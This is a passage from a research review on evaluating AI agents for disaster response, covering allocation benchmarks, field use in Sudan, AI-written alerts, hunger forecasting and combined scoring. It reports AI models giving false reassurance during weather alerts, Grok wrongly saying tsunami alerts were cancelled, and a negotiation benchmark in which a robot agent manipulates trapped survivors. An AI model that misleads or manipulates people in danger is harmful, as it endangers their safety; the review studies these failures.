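Pokharel and colleagues emphasise that Llama always had the fewest cycles and Qwen always had the most stable lists, so which model looks best depends on the measure. Llama's lead on cycles is clear. Qwen's lead on stability is large for families but too small to matter for emergency patients, where the best and worst models differ by 0.002.

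Even Llama's best result contains many contradictions. Its ζ of 0.93 for single adults means that about 1.8% of groups of three form cycles. If Llama compared every pair of the 325 people, roughly 100,000 of the 5.7 million groups would form cycles.

The stability scores are far better than the previous year's. Llama 3 8B, which appears in both studies, went from producing two almost unrelated lists of families to producing two that agreed on 94% of pairs. The researchers rewrote the prompt to define vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years despite getting help now. They also asked for a short reason with each answer and allowed ties. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which change helped most, but much of the earlier instability evidently came from how the researchers used the model. The newer study does not test whether the more stable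 lists agree better with the VI-SPDAT or with caseworkers.

An agency could run a small test on a model before using it. Pokharel and colleagues suggest having the model compare every pair in a sample of 30 people, which takes 435 questions, and calculating ζ. If ζ is low, the model's answers contradict each other, and asking about more pairs will not fix that. If ζ is high but the list still changes between runs, more comparisons should help.

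### Blame and the last kidney

A model can be consistent and still rank people on grounds that others reject. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harming their health. Patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs, which may have contributed to the illness, but has since stopped. The model can give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide randomly. It also rates how responsible B is and whether deciding on the basis of B's behaviour would be unfair. The researchers tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, and compared all 12 with people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

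Models and people held patients responsible for such behaviour to almost the same degree, with average ratings in a related set of cases of 4.43 out of 5 for models and 4.42 for people. But people gave the kidney to A 67.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% for models without extended reasoning and 9.4% for models with it. Most models nearly always chose to decide randomly, but Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time.

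Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgment and consequence, but acknowledge that the models' choices were consistent with their stated views. The models rated a decision based on B's behaviour as unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people, and then declined to make one. Most models that held B highly responsible but chose randomly acknowledged that responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside in favour of equal treatment. There is a gap only if responsibility for an illness should count against someone who needs a kidney, which is the point in dispute.

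The patient's knowledge also affected the models' choices more than people's. Models without extended reasoning gave A the kidney 37.4% of the time when B had known the risks, but 12.6% when B had no easy way to find out. Their choices were similar whether a patient had received false information or none.

These results seem to conflict with FairFund-Bench, where models gave much less money to applicants whose hardship had a stigmatised cause. The kidney question offers a lottery and makes blame the only difference between two patients, so the model may recognise that the question is about blame. Lukk also limited the models' reasoning, and in the kidney study the models without extended reasoning favoured the blameless patient more often. Giving both tasks to the same models would help separate these explanations. Until then, an agency should not assume that a model which ignores blame when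 choosing between two patients will also ignore it when comparing many varied applications.

### Whose answer counts as right

Suppose the boat in the flood can reach one more house before dark, and people are waiting in two. In the first, a man who ignored the evacuation order has a broken leg and cannot walk, but he is alert and his breathing and pulse are normal. In the second, an 80-year-old woman has a few scratches and a chronic heart condition. She lives alone and has very little money.

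START puts the man first because his injury counts as delayed and the woman's as minor. The humanitarian principle of impartiality probably does too, because his need is more urgent. A questionnaire like the VI-SPDAT, which counts long-term illness among other problems, might put the woman first, and many members of the public might do the same once they heard about the evacuation order. An agent that sends the boat to the man therefore passes a test based on START but may fail one based on public opinion.

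The results for real models show the same thing. Two-thirds of people disagree with choosing randomly between the kidney patients, but doing so fits a principle of equal treatment for equal need. The seven models that favoured lower-risk households matched the views of some of the public but went against the homelessness services' policy. Official rules also conflict with one another. Homelessness services try to put the most vulnerable first, while responders using START withhold treatment from people who are unlikely to survive, so a model that applied one field's rule in the other would make serious mistakes.

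Experts are an imperfect standard because they disagree too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians for 53.1% of children, while ChatGPT 4o did so for 76.1%. The model looks better than the nurses only because the researchers counted the physicians as correct. In a much larger comparison, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, the best of seven models matched physicians' levels for 61.7% of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. It is hard to say how bad that is without knowing how often two of those physicians would have agreed.

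Written protocols also differ. According to *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm*, PRIOR is designed to mark too many people as urgent, while mSTaRT marks fewer but misses some who are critically ill. Researchers can compare protocols by checking what happened to the patients, such as whether they needed life-saving treatment. This is probably the best standard for judging whether a model recognises urgency, but it cannot determine whether to use the boat for the person in most danger or the one with the best chance of surviving.

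*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can make triage decisions according to a standard they are given. Its 62 scenarios have no single right answer. Each choice has a label showing how it relates to one of six attributes, including following protocol, fairness, saving the most people and "moral desert", which means favouring patients who behaved well. The tester tells the model which attribute to show and whether to show a lot or a little of it, and the model is correct if its choice matches that instruction.

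Without instructions, Llama 2 13B, an old and fairly small model, matched the target about half the time. When the researchers described the target and combined several of the model's answers, it matched 83% of the time for high levels of an attribute and 86% for low levels. So a model's default preferences may matter less than the agency's instructions. A relief agency could use this method to make an agent follow the agency's policy on urgent need, but an official could just as easily use it to punish people for ignoring evacuation orders. A test for the flood should therefore state the agency's rule in the prompt and include cases like the man with the broken leg to see whether the agent follows it.

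## AI in actual crises, from Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms to public alerts and food aid

Most of the tests described so far put models in invented or reconstructed situations. In real emergencies, people mostly use AI that is simpler than an LLM agent, such as an ordinary chatbot or software that forecasts hunger. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, identified 1,179 AI products that could support emergency managers in the United States. Just over half were for responding to disasters, and few served survivors directly. The researchers did not observe which products agencies used or how well they worked, and they say research is still needed on whether language models can effectively support emergency management.

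### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

The fullest account of volunteers using chatbots in a crisis comes from Sudan, where war began in April 2023. About 33.7 million people there urgently need humanitarian aid, and 37% of health facilities are not working. International organisations have struggled to reach many of the people in need, so local volunteers do much of the relief work through Emergency Response Rooms, named after the WhatsApp groups in which they first organised. Over 700 Rooms have more than 26,000 volunteers, whose work includes running community kitchens, supporting hospitals and providing safe spaces for women.

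Ali, Lee and colleagues surveyed 89 volunteers and interviewed 15 for *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026). Nine of the interviewees had used generative AI in this work. Two of the researchers belong to the network, and one of them sent the survey to contacts there, who passed it on. Some volunteers with internet access helped others complete it in person. The sample does not represent the whole network, and the volunteers in the most danger were probably the least likely to take part.

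Of the 89 volunteers, 49 used generative AI for their work in the Emergency Response Rooms, 30 did not and 10 were unsure. The most common uses were translation (22 of the 49), data analysis (21) and social media posts (20). ChatGPT was the most popular tool, followed by Gemini, and nearly all users ran these tools on their own phones.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI is useful in fast-paced work | 65.2% | 25.8% |
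| Its information is usually accurate | 41.6% | 34.8% |
| It understands local words, places and context in Sudan | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| My internet connection is stable enough to use it | 44.9% | 38.2% |
| I can charge my device when I need to | 47.2% | 39.3% |
| I usually need to verify its output | 70.8% | 16.9% |
| I cannot rely on it in urgent situations without human review | 62.9% | 21.3% |

At least 23.6% of respondents thought the tools were useful but did not agree that they were usually accurate. A tool that makes mistakes can still be useful because a volunteer can correct a flawed draft faster than they can write a report from scratch.

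Ali and colleagues argue that war makes generative AI most useful where its answers are hardest to check. In their starkest example, a girl has a seizure while sheltering from fighting, and taking her to a doctor would put her life at risk. The volunteer who described this was giving a hypothetical, so it is not evidence that a chatbot has treated anyone. The same volunteer had used chatbots to find activities for frightened children and ways to move people away from the sound of gunfire. Asking a chatbot for games is safer than leaving a child to talk to it, because a volunteer in the room can see whether a game is calming the child and stop if it isn't.

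In another case, a volunteer inspecting the solar panels at a dialysis centre had no tape measure and doubted he could safely return, so he gave Gemini photographs and asked whether shadows would fall on the panels. He took its assessment to the engineer, who said he had already accounted for the problem and would deal with it. The check worked, but it is unclear whether Gemini's answer changed anything.

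The interviewees were more sceptical about using AI to decide what people needed. One said a project's cost could change within a week because prices and exchange rates were unstable. Another used AI to organise material but never to come up with a project, because "AI does not know the actual situation". Searching the web would not entirely solve this, since there may be no written record yet that a well has run dry or that a hundred families arrived last night.

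### What volunteers kept from the chatbot

A volunteer who ran programmes for women kept online lists of the people she helped but would not upload them to a chatbot, even to turn a handwritten page into a PDF. She also withheld account numbers and records of payments to volunteers. Another volunteer asked a chatbot for a general project description, then added the names and budget himself. Such limits may be hard to follow, since three other volunteers who described similar ones also seemed to upload names, numbers or original records, though they may have removed identifying details first.

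Carrying a phone was dangerous for some people because armed groups could search it and treat its messages or search history as proof of support for the other side. One volunteer who worked on the front lines left his phone at the hospital or hid it, and did not have it when he was arrested. Tests such as AgentComm-Bench can delay or lose an agent's messages, but they don't cover cases where carrying the device could get its owner killed.

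Power cuts and network failures left other volunteers with backlogs of work. Amnesty International warned in 2024 that an internet shutdown in Sudan threatened humanitarian and emergency services. In some rooms, people with better connections handled the AI work for everyone else. This gives more volunteers access to AI, but the person using the chatbot may not be the one who knows the local situation. If the network between them fails, the chatbot's answers may go unchecked.

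Language caused problems with both local communities and donors. Nearly half of the respondents thought AI output was worse in Arabic or local dialects than in English. Near the border with Chad, many people do not understand Arabic at all, so even a perfect Arabic leaflet would not help them. Volunteers also write to mainly English-speaking donors. One team wrote a proposal itself and used AI only to organise it and make tables, but the donor suspected AI had written the whole thing. Ali and colleagues advise donors to judge the evidence for a report's claims instead of guessing who wrote it.

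Volunteers decide for themselves whether to act on an AI's answer. Sometimes they check it alone, and sometimes a colleague with the right expertise reviews it. A volunteer who worked on finances said that anyone who failed to check the output was responsible for the mistake and could not blame the AI. A mistake may also harm the people the room serves or cause the room to lose its funding.

The study provides good evidence that some volunteers use these tools and have thought hard about the risks, but much weaker evidence that the tools help. All but one of the interviewees declined to share their screens, for understandable security reasons, so the researchers could not check how well the tools worked. They also cannot separate the effects of choosing to use the tools from the effects of location. About 70% of survey respondents supported the Darfur or Kordofan regions, but only one of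 the nine users interviewed was based there, compared with three of the six non-users.

### Warnings written with AI

Officials elsewhere are also using chatbots informally. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) found that some US emergency managers had access to approved tools, while others used personal accounts and entered only public information because their organisations' rules were unclear. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most agencies do not permit generative AI, but that experts think staff already use it widely. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than a rule requiring a second person to check the output, because the ban gives them a reason to hide their use.

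In October 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet" of high winds, wanting to focus people's attention on the danger to the county. The graphic was inaccurate. One person had decided what to publish, and the graphic was already public when a meteorologist raised the problem with Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama.

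These tools are appealing because emergency managers often write in jargon or leave out things they assume everyone knows. In *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2025), Sutton advises them to describe the threat and its consequences, identify the area by familiar landmarks and explain what people should do. A sample alert on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, about a train leaking ammonia in a fictional county, instead orders "all persons in ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols". A clearer version would be: "A derailed train is leaking poisonous gas. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, go indoors now and stay there. Do not try to leave the area." A language model can write this in seconds, but an official still has to check that the alert names the correct side of each road.

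Testing how a warning is worded is easier than testing whether it works. For *CrisiText* (2025), a dataset of warning messages for training language models, people read about an unfolding emergency and compared a message intended to be good with one intended to be bad. Four people judged each of 30 messages, and two experts judged 50 each. This comparison can show whether readers prefer the better wording, but not whether someone who received the message would leave home in time.

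*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) used real US weather alerts to test how often a Claude-based assistant gave false reassurance when answering questions about the weather. A reply counted as false reassurance if it implied conditions were calm while an official alert was in force. The test varied the assistant's instructions and whether it had access to the alerts.

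| Assistant | Replies with false reassurance |
|---|---|
| Could see alerts, with the product's own instructions | 0 of 66 |
| Could see alerts, with neutral instructions | 0 of 69 |
| Could not see alerts, with neutral instructions | 26 of 69 |
| Could not see alerts, but told to disclose this | 31 of 69 |

None of the 57 bad replies explicitly denied that there was an alert. For example, an assistant might suggest a raincoat for an evening walk during a tornado warning. Telling the assistant to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help, and the small increase could easily be due to chance. Automated text matching missed 53 of the 57, so a company relying on it could have concluded that its assistant was almost perfectly safe.

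Access to the alerts solved one problem but did not prevent false alarms. With neutral instructions, the assistant raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases where there was no alert, compared with none under the product's own instructions. People who get warnings on ordinary days may learn to ignore them. The product's instructions therefore did best on both counts, but the result needs some caution because one person labelled all the replies and the product's results include three fewer replies than the others. Fadurudeen also reports that a text limit made the system fail on complex cases, which may explain the missing replies. The system also took in some of the weather service's test alerts as real.

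Nobody reviews each reply from a public chatbot the way an official can review a drafted alert before sending it. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, wrongly told users that officials had cancelled tsunami alerts, according to Beaty's *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025). Someone who believed this might have returned to the beach before anyone could correct the error.

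The evidence on whether people trust AI-written messages is mixed. Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, reports that people often found AI-generated disaster preparedness messages more credible than human ones. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* summarises research on companies in trouble, which found AI-written responses less credible than human ones. FSU's *SCOM Assistant Professor Publishes Article on AI-Scripted Responses to Crises* describes another experiment on organisations' crisis statements, in which participants did not necessarily mind a label saying that AI had written the message. The Texas finding is probably the most relevant to public alerts, because a company apologising for a scandal has a different relationship with its audience from a county warning residents about a flood. But credibility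 helps only if the message is correct, since a warning that sends people the wrong way does more harm if they believe it.

Agencies are adopting AI before this evidence is available. Jaromin's *How AI is helping responders shift from reactive to proactive disaster planning* describes BEACON, an AI-powered system that Florida is introducing to communicate with the public before, during and after emergencies. The rollout shows demand, but only a comparison with ordinary alerts would show whether people receive better warnings or act on them sooner.

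### Forecasting hunger in Somalia

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, uses AI to help decide where to send supplies. Its main tool for this in Somalia, HungerMap Live, is forecasting software rather than an LLM agent. It combines data such as rainfall, food prices, conflict and nutrition to estimate where people are hungry and where conditions are likely to get worse. WFP launched it in 2020 and added new predictive features in April 2026. Another WFP tool, SKAI, finds damaged buildings in satellite images. According to Ali and colleagues, responders used it after the 2022 floods in Pakistan and the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye.

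allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service, credits HungerMap Live with identifying an urgent need in the district of Burhakaba. WFP then gave food assistance to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who leads WFP's analysis of hunger in Somalia, says the agency knew about the danger before malnutrition led to displacement or death.

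These figures show that WFP used the forecast and delivered aid. To show that the forecast saved lives, researchers would need to know what WFP would have done without it. Staff might have chosen Burhakaba anyway based on clinic reports, or sent the same food to another district where people were just as hungry. A useful study could compare how early the software and ordinary field reports identified the same crises, and count the crises each missed.

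WFP's staff make the final decision, using the software alongside assessments on the ground. These assessments should catch some false alarms, because a team can visit a district and find that conditions are better than predicted. They may help less with districts that the software misses, since nobody may think to send a team there. Conflict makes errors harder to find because it limits the data that researchers need to check a forecast.

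WFP can reach only one in ten people in need in Somalia, where 6 million face crisis levels of hunger. The forecast can help it find the worst-affected communities, but even a perfect forecast would leave WFP staff to decide whether to give full rations to some people or smaller ones to more. Renk says that better evidence for setting priorities "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable".

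### A chatbot that finds a shelter

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CrisisChat* combines a language model with forecasting software, which estimates what will happen, and optimisation software, which searches for the plan that best meets a stated goal within given limits. This combination makes it closer to the agents in this field's benchmarks. It is an early prototype for directing people to shelters during floods, and the team is looking for funding and partners to develop it further.

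Shelter apps usually send people to the nearest shelter, which can fill it while others are half empty. Suppose 100 people live near a school with room for 50, and a sports hall with room for 200 is ten minutes further away. An app that sends everyone to the school forces 50 of them to travel again, perhaps through deeper water. CrisisChat predicts where it will flood and where people are likely to go, including people who aren't using the chatbot. Its optimisation software then balances each user's journey against future crowding at all the shelters. The language model lets users ask for help in ordinary words and gives them the recommendation.

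This division of labour is sensible because the language model does not have to work out the allocation itself. The model could still misinterpret a request, for example by missing that someone uses a wheelchair, or give the wrong address for the right shelter. Ordinary code could check the address against the optimiser's answer before the user sees it.

The software may also send a family to a more distant shelter to leave room for others, a fairness decision the family may not notice. An emergency agency should decide how much further is reasonable and tell people why the nearest shelter may not be the recommended one. The family still decides whether to go, and they bear the risk of the longer journey if the flood forecast is wrong.

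The team also hopes to let users send reports and photographs of impassable roads to emergency managers, with checks on whether they are genuine. This could give the desk in the flood a recent photograph of the bridge instead of one without a timestamp. The feature is still only planned, and CrisisChat provides evidence of a promising design but not yet of use or benefit in a disaster.

### Chatbots for survivors of violence

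Humanitarian organisations are also considering chatbots for women and girls who have survived rape, domestic abuse and other gender-based violence. In *Enabling access or automating empathy?* (2025), Spencer and Masboungi conclude that the benefits of AI talking therapy for these survivors do not yet outweigh the risks, especially in wars and humanitarian emergencies. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and examined five mental health chatbots, but did not interview survivors.

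The case for these chatbots is that many survivors have no other help. Aid cuts have closed services, fighting can make clinics impossible to reach, and shame keeps some women from using the services that remain. In some countries, service providers must report rape to the police, which deters survivors who do not want a criminal case. A private conversation at any hour could be valuable to these survivors. There is also some evidence from richer countries such as the UK, where AI tools from the company Limbic reportedly increased referrals to specialised mental health care by 15%, with larger increases among people who face more stigma.

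But Limbic's tools led people to existing human services. Spencer and Masboungi found no evidence that chatbots work for crisis counselling or for treating the effects of trauma. Most evaluations looked at loneliness and anxiety, and some companies measured success by how much people used their chatbots. Wysa, for instance, advertised 500 million conversations, a figure that doesn't measure how many people got better.

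Using the chatbot may also make a survivor less safe. Women in many places share phones with relatives, so the person who hurt her may read her messages. All five chatbots promised confidentiality, but the terms for ChatCare, run by the Kenya Red Cross, said that it could not guarantee data security and that users should not share sensitive information. If the authorities obtained her messages, she could lose the choice of whether to report the attack. The chatbot may also misunderstand her, since survivors often describe violence indirectly or in local expressions.

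Chatbots may not always be available either. When one of the researchers posed as a survivor and disclosed violence, a chatbot repeatedly replied that its servers seemed to be down. Another chatbot, Elomia, recognised the subject and offered a crisis hotline. That is a reasonable safeguard, but Spencer and Masboungi warn that a survivor who has just found the courage to speak may give up when a chatbot sends her elsewhere.

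Every company or charity in the review said its chatbot was not for people in crisis, but people in crisis may use it anyway. Chayn, an organisation run by survivors and their allies, withdrew its information chatbot in 2020 after finding that people were using it as a crisis service. No professional checks the advice from such a chatbot, so the survivor has to decide alone whether to follow it. None of the five providers accepted liability for mistakes. Spencer and Masboungi argue that the humanitarian agency deploying the chatbot should be accountable, though they note that agencies already have a poor record of answering to the people they serve.

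They recommend using chatbots only where human services exist, with quick and confidential referrals. This would make chatbots safer, but it would also exclude women who have no other help, for whom the case for chatbots is strongest. Testing a chatbot properly may also be expensive. One UK company estimated $170,000 for the first six weeks alone, money that an agency could spend on local caseworkers.

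A tool for caseworkers avoids some of these problems. AnenaSawa, a text-message chatbot designed for South Sudan, gives information to people who run services and helps caseworkers refer survivors to care. A caseworker can call the clinic to check that it is open before a survivor risks the journey.

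## Comparing the tests and combining the three scores

An agency choosing a model for the flood desk would want to test how well it talks to the woman, works out the state of the bridge and divides the water kits. Nearly every test described so far covers only part of this job. One benchmark aims to cover all three tasks but falls well short.

Long, Liu and Xu (2026) introduce the Disaster Emotional Support & Rescue Dataset (DESRD) in *EmoMAS*, a paper about negotiating with people in emotional situations. The dataset has 100 invented scenarios in which a robot dog talks to someone trapped by an earthquake, fire or flood. They say it assesses empathy, situational reasoning and fair decisions about supplies together. Each case lists the type of disaster, the survivor's condition, how long the survivor can probably last, when rescuers should arrive, what the survivor needs and an argument for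 the robot to use. But it describes only one survivor and no stock of supplies, so the robot has nothing to divide.

The robot and the survivor negotiate over minutes. The robot starts from the rescuers' estimated arrival time, and another language model, playing the survivor, says how long it can hold out. Both are instructed to move gradually towards the other's number. If the rescuers need longer, the survivor should try to raise its estimate by 5 to 10 minutes at a time. But someone whose oxygen will run out in 40 minutes cannot agree to last 60, and a robot could succeed in this test by talking the survivor into a false number. The format makes more sense for the paper's other three datasets, which concern debts, surgery dates and teenagers' bedtimes, because people can agree on those.

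The main scores are how often the two agree, how many rounds they take and how much the rescue time changes. If *T* is the first estimate and *A* the agreed time, the printed formula for the change is

O = (A − T) / T.

Long and colleagues interpret a positive value as a faster rescue. However, cutting the wait from 60 minutes to 45 gives (45 − 60)/60 = −0.25, so the formula as printed gives longer waits higher scores. GPT-5 also judges whether the robot shows the emotion it was told to show, whether that emotion fits its offer, and whether the robot deceives or coerces the survivor. None of the scores measures fairness or whether the robot understood the situation.

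The researchers' own method reached agreement in 60% or 65% of conversations, depending on the model. In another experiment they report 100% success in "calming distressed victims", but success only means that the two sides settled on a number. The manipulation scores are more useful. When survivors put pressure on the robot, the method had a manipulation rate of 51.4% with GPT-4o mini, against 42.4% for a method that chose psychologically natural emotions. The less manipulative method reached agreement less often in the main experiment, at 36% or 46%, so an agency that looked only at agreement would pick the more manipulative robot.

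### The tests side by side

In this table, "situation" covers finding facts, planning and giving directions, and "allocation" covers both dividing things and deciding who comes first.

| Test | Ability scored | What the model produces | People involved | Source of the standard | About disasters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological First Aid by AI | Support | Replies to 9–12 fixed prompts | Scripted survivors | Red Cross and Red Crescent trainers' form | Yes |
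| DistressBench | Support | A conversation, with only the last reply scored | Users written by clinicians | Clinicians' rubrics | No |
| DORA | Situation | Many tool calls | None | Experts' solutions | Yes |
| DisasterBench | Situation | One written plan | None | Answer key | Yes |
| Guide Me Out | Situation | Messages over up to 20 turns | Simulated civilians | Civilians saved or lost | Yes |
| CREW-Wildfire | Situation | Many actions by a team | Simulated civilians | Points for trees and lives | Yes |
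| DispatchMAS | Situation, some support | A whole call | Simulated callers based on hospital records | Physicians' ratings | No, medical emergencies |
| Social Welfare Function Benchmark | Allocation | About 100 rounds of choices | Smaller models as workers | Equality multiplied by return | No |
| FairFund-Bench | Allocation | Ratings, rankings or sums of money | Invented applicants | Equal treatment and human views on blame | No |
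| TRIAGE | Allocation | One category per patient | Written patient descriptions | Medical trainers | Yes |
| Street-Level AI | Allocation | Choices between two households | Real people's records | Questionnaire and caseworkers | No |
| DESRD | Some support | A negotiation | Simulated survivors | Agreement, time and a model judge | Yes |

None of these tests involves a real person in danger talking to the model. The two tests in which a model divides something among several recipients are not about disasters, and in TRIAGE the model sorts casualties but does not allocate supplies. Other kinds of work also lack a complete test. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) analysed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents and found none that met all its criteria for guiding use by public bodies.

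An agency cannot get a meaningful overall score by adding up one published score for each ability, because the tests used different models and very different scales. DistressBench scores are percentages, whereas a team in CREW-Wildfire can finish thousands of points below zero.

### Three agents with the same average

Suppose the agency runs its own three tests on three invented agents and puts the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

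| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 90 | 75 | 95 |
| Situation | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| Allocation | 45 | 75 | 70 |
| **Average** | **75** | **75** | **75** |
| Lowest score | 45 | 75 | 60 |
| Average with support counted twice | 78.75 | 75 | 80 |
| Average with situation counted twice | 78.75 | 75 | 71.25 |
| Average with allocation counted twice | 67.5 | 75 | 73.75 |

Any of the three agents can rank first, depending on how the scores are combined. Doubling the weight of the support score puts C first, doubling situational reasoning puts A first, and doubling allocation puts B first. Ranking the agents by their lowest score gives the order B, C, A. The test results are the same each time, so the agency is deciding what matters when it chooses a formula.

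An average lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Agent A scores 15 points higher than B on both support and situational reasoning but 30 points lower on allocation, so their averages are equal. But A's strengths and its weakness affect different people. The woman on the phone gets a kinder and better-informed conversation, while a settlement that never speaks to the agent may go without water. Ranking by the lowest score prevents this trade-off but is too strict, since it would place an agent that scored 76 on everything above one that scored 100, 100 and 75.

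As a compromise, the agency can set a floor for each score. If it requires at least 60 on each ability, it rejects A but still needs another rule to choose between B and C. It should also repeat the tests, because C's lowest score is exactly 60 and a drop of one point on another run would reject it. The right floor also depends on the job. If a spreadsheet divides the kits and staff check the numbers, the agent's allocation score hardly matters, and A becomes the obvious choice.

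Equal weights can still give the abilities unequal influence. If the agency switched to an allocation test that spread the agents out more, doubling each one's distance from 75, A would score 15 on allocation, B would still score 75 and C would score 65. The plain averages would become 65, 75 and 73.3, which puts the agents in the same order as counting the old allocation score twice. A test has little influence when nearly every agent gets the same score. Most models on DistressBench met nearly all the criteria about not shaming the user, so even a heavy weight on those criteria would barely separate the better models.

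In real results, too, which system does better can depend on the measure. In the simulated rescues of *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025), a simple fixed rule saved 34 victims in total, while the best language model averaged 28.5. But the best models were more consistent than the rule at putting urgent cases first. Someone who cares mainly about reaching the most urgent cases might therefore choose a model, even though the rule saved more people.

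Scores from separate tests don't show how often an agent gets all three parts of the same case right, and no formula for combining them can recover that. If B's scores are treated as success rates, it gets each part of the job right in 75% of cases. It gets all three right in 75% of cases if its failures always happen together, about 42% (0.75³) if they are independent, and only 25% if no two ever happen in the same case. The same reasoning gives a range of 25% to 45% for A and 25% to 60% for C. To find out where an agent falls in its range, the agency has to test all three abilities in the same case.

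### Calming people before telling them what to do

Testing abilities together would matter even more if one helped or harmed another. Comforting the woman takes time the agent could spend on the bridge, but she may take in instructions better once she is calmer.

In *Simulating Crisis Cognition*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 1,813 language-model agents personalities to simulate people in hurricanes, using real records of wind speed and air pressure. Each agent wrote its reasoning about the danger and then a reply. Some agents received only survival instructions from hurricane manuals, some received emotional support and instructions together, and some received support first and instructions once their written reasoning showed less stress.

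GPT-4o rated the anxiety in each reply from 1 to 10. A program counted the survival actions in each reply, such as turning off the gas or checking on neighbours, excluding any the agent said it could not do.

| Model playing the person | Instructions only: anxiety, actions | Support and instructions together: anxiety, actions | Support first: anxiety, actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.75, 0.75 | 4.83, 0.10 | 3.57, 4.47 |
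| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.75, 0.46 | 5.82, 0.05 | 7.17, 4.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.43, 0.69 | 3.30, 0.18 | 3.68, 5.74 |

Adding support to the instructions made the agents calmer but almost eliminated their plans, which Yuan and colleagues call a "sedative effect". Giving support before the instructions produced far more planned actions than combining them, with all three models. If people responded the same way, support and practical help would conflict in one message but reinforce each other when support came first. Scoring only calmness would not reveal the loss of planning. For Llama, the combined message would score highest, even though the agents planned almost nothing after receiving it.

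The results describe how language models write when told to play frightened people, and Yuan and colleagues present them as a hypothesis for studies with humans. Two graduate students checked 100 of the replies, and their counts of actions correlated with the program's at 0.91, which supports the counting but not the realism of the agents. Giving support first also involves more interaction than sending a single message, as the researchers acknowledge, and the extra exchange could explain part of the gain. GPT-4o judged anxiety in its own replies, but this could not affect the action counts, which showed the same pattern in the other two models.

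The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the main results, agents that received support before instructions planned six to ten times as many actions as agents that received only instructions. In a second experiment, they planned only 65% more (3.50 actions versus 2.12). A third group in that experiment, which the researchers told to suppress emotion and reason about the danger, became the calmest but planned only 2.19 actions, so calmness alone did little to increase planning in these simulations.

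A plan may also be a bad one. The program's list of survival actions includes evacuating and staying indoors, so the woman on the upper floor could earn credit for deciding to drive over the bridge even if it was under water. To connect support with situational reasoning, the test would have to check whether the planned action was safe in that flood.

Even with this result, an agent should sometimes give instructions before comfort, because psychological first aid starts with immediate danger. If water has reached the stairs, the woman first needs to hear "take the children up to the top floor." A human study could compare a short instruction like this, followed by support, with the orders Yuan and colleagues tried.

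Researchers can also look for a conflict within a single reply. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) collects replies from 18 models to 230 requests for advice and flags those that neglect what the user was trying to achieve. The same check would suit a disaster line, where a long, sympathetic answer about how frightening floods are should lose marks if the woman still does not know whether to leave.

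### Trade-offs in a Red Cross game

*Development of a Disaster Simulation Research & Training Platform*, by Dai and Gottron, describes a game that Carnegie Mellon University is developing with the American Red Cross and that focuses on the people making decisions. Players distribute shelter, food and specialist staff across a map while floods spread and infrastructure fails. An emergency vehicle may break down halfway through, so players may need to change a plan that worked at the start. AI agents can give suggestions and explain them in a chat.

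The game records each decision and each change in the simulated disaster, so researchers can study how players handle three conflicts. The first is between acting quickly and waiting for better information, as with the truck and the bridge. The second is between helping a place whose needs are known and helping one whose needs are uncertain but could be worse. The third is between serving the hardest-hit communities and serving those easiest to reach.

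The full record shows choices that the final outcome can hide. Suppose two players each deliver 80 kits by noon. One sent a truck immediately, and the bridge happened to be passable. The other spent 20 minutes checking the bridge and then found a faster route. Their totals are the same, but the record shows that only the second player gave up time for information. A researcher could repeat the scenario with less reliable reports to see how long each player would wait.

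The developers can alter the AI's recommendations to see when players rely on them. They also plan to give the AI agents human reasoning flaws such as anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first estimate. These features could show whether a good AI adviser improves a human team's decisions, which testing the model alone cannot show. Dai and Gottron report no results so far and describe no measure of emotional support. Adding a frightened caller would fit naturally, since players already deal with communities and supplies.

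### What a joint test has to hold fixed

A low score on one ability may mean that the agent is bad at it, not that the agent gave it up for another. The models playing mayor in the Social Welfare Function Benchmark, for example, tended to distribute work unequally without getting much output in return. To identify a trade-off, a tester has to know which combinations of scores were achievable.

One way is to give an agent the same case with different time limits. In an invented version of the flood, calming the woman takes 5 minutes, checking the bridge takes 4 and confirming what the settlements need takes 6. The agent can do only one task at a time, so all three take 15 minutes.

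| Minutes available | What a perfect agent can finish | What it means if the agent drops one job |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | All three | It lacks a skill or planned badly |
| 12 | Any two | It had to choose, and the choice shows its priorities |

If an agent finishes everything in 15 minutes but hangs up on the woman when it has only 12, it has put the bridge and the kits ahead of her, and the agency can decide whether it agrees with that choice. An agent that neglects her even with 15 minutes has a different problem that changing the formula for its total score will not fix.

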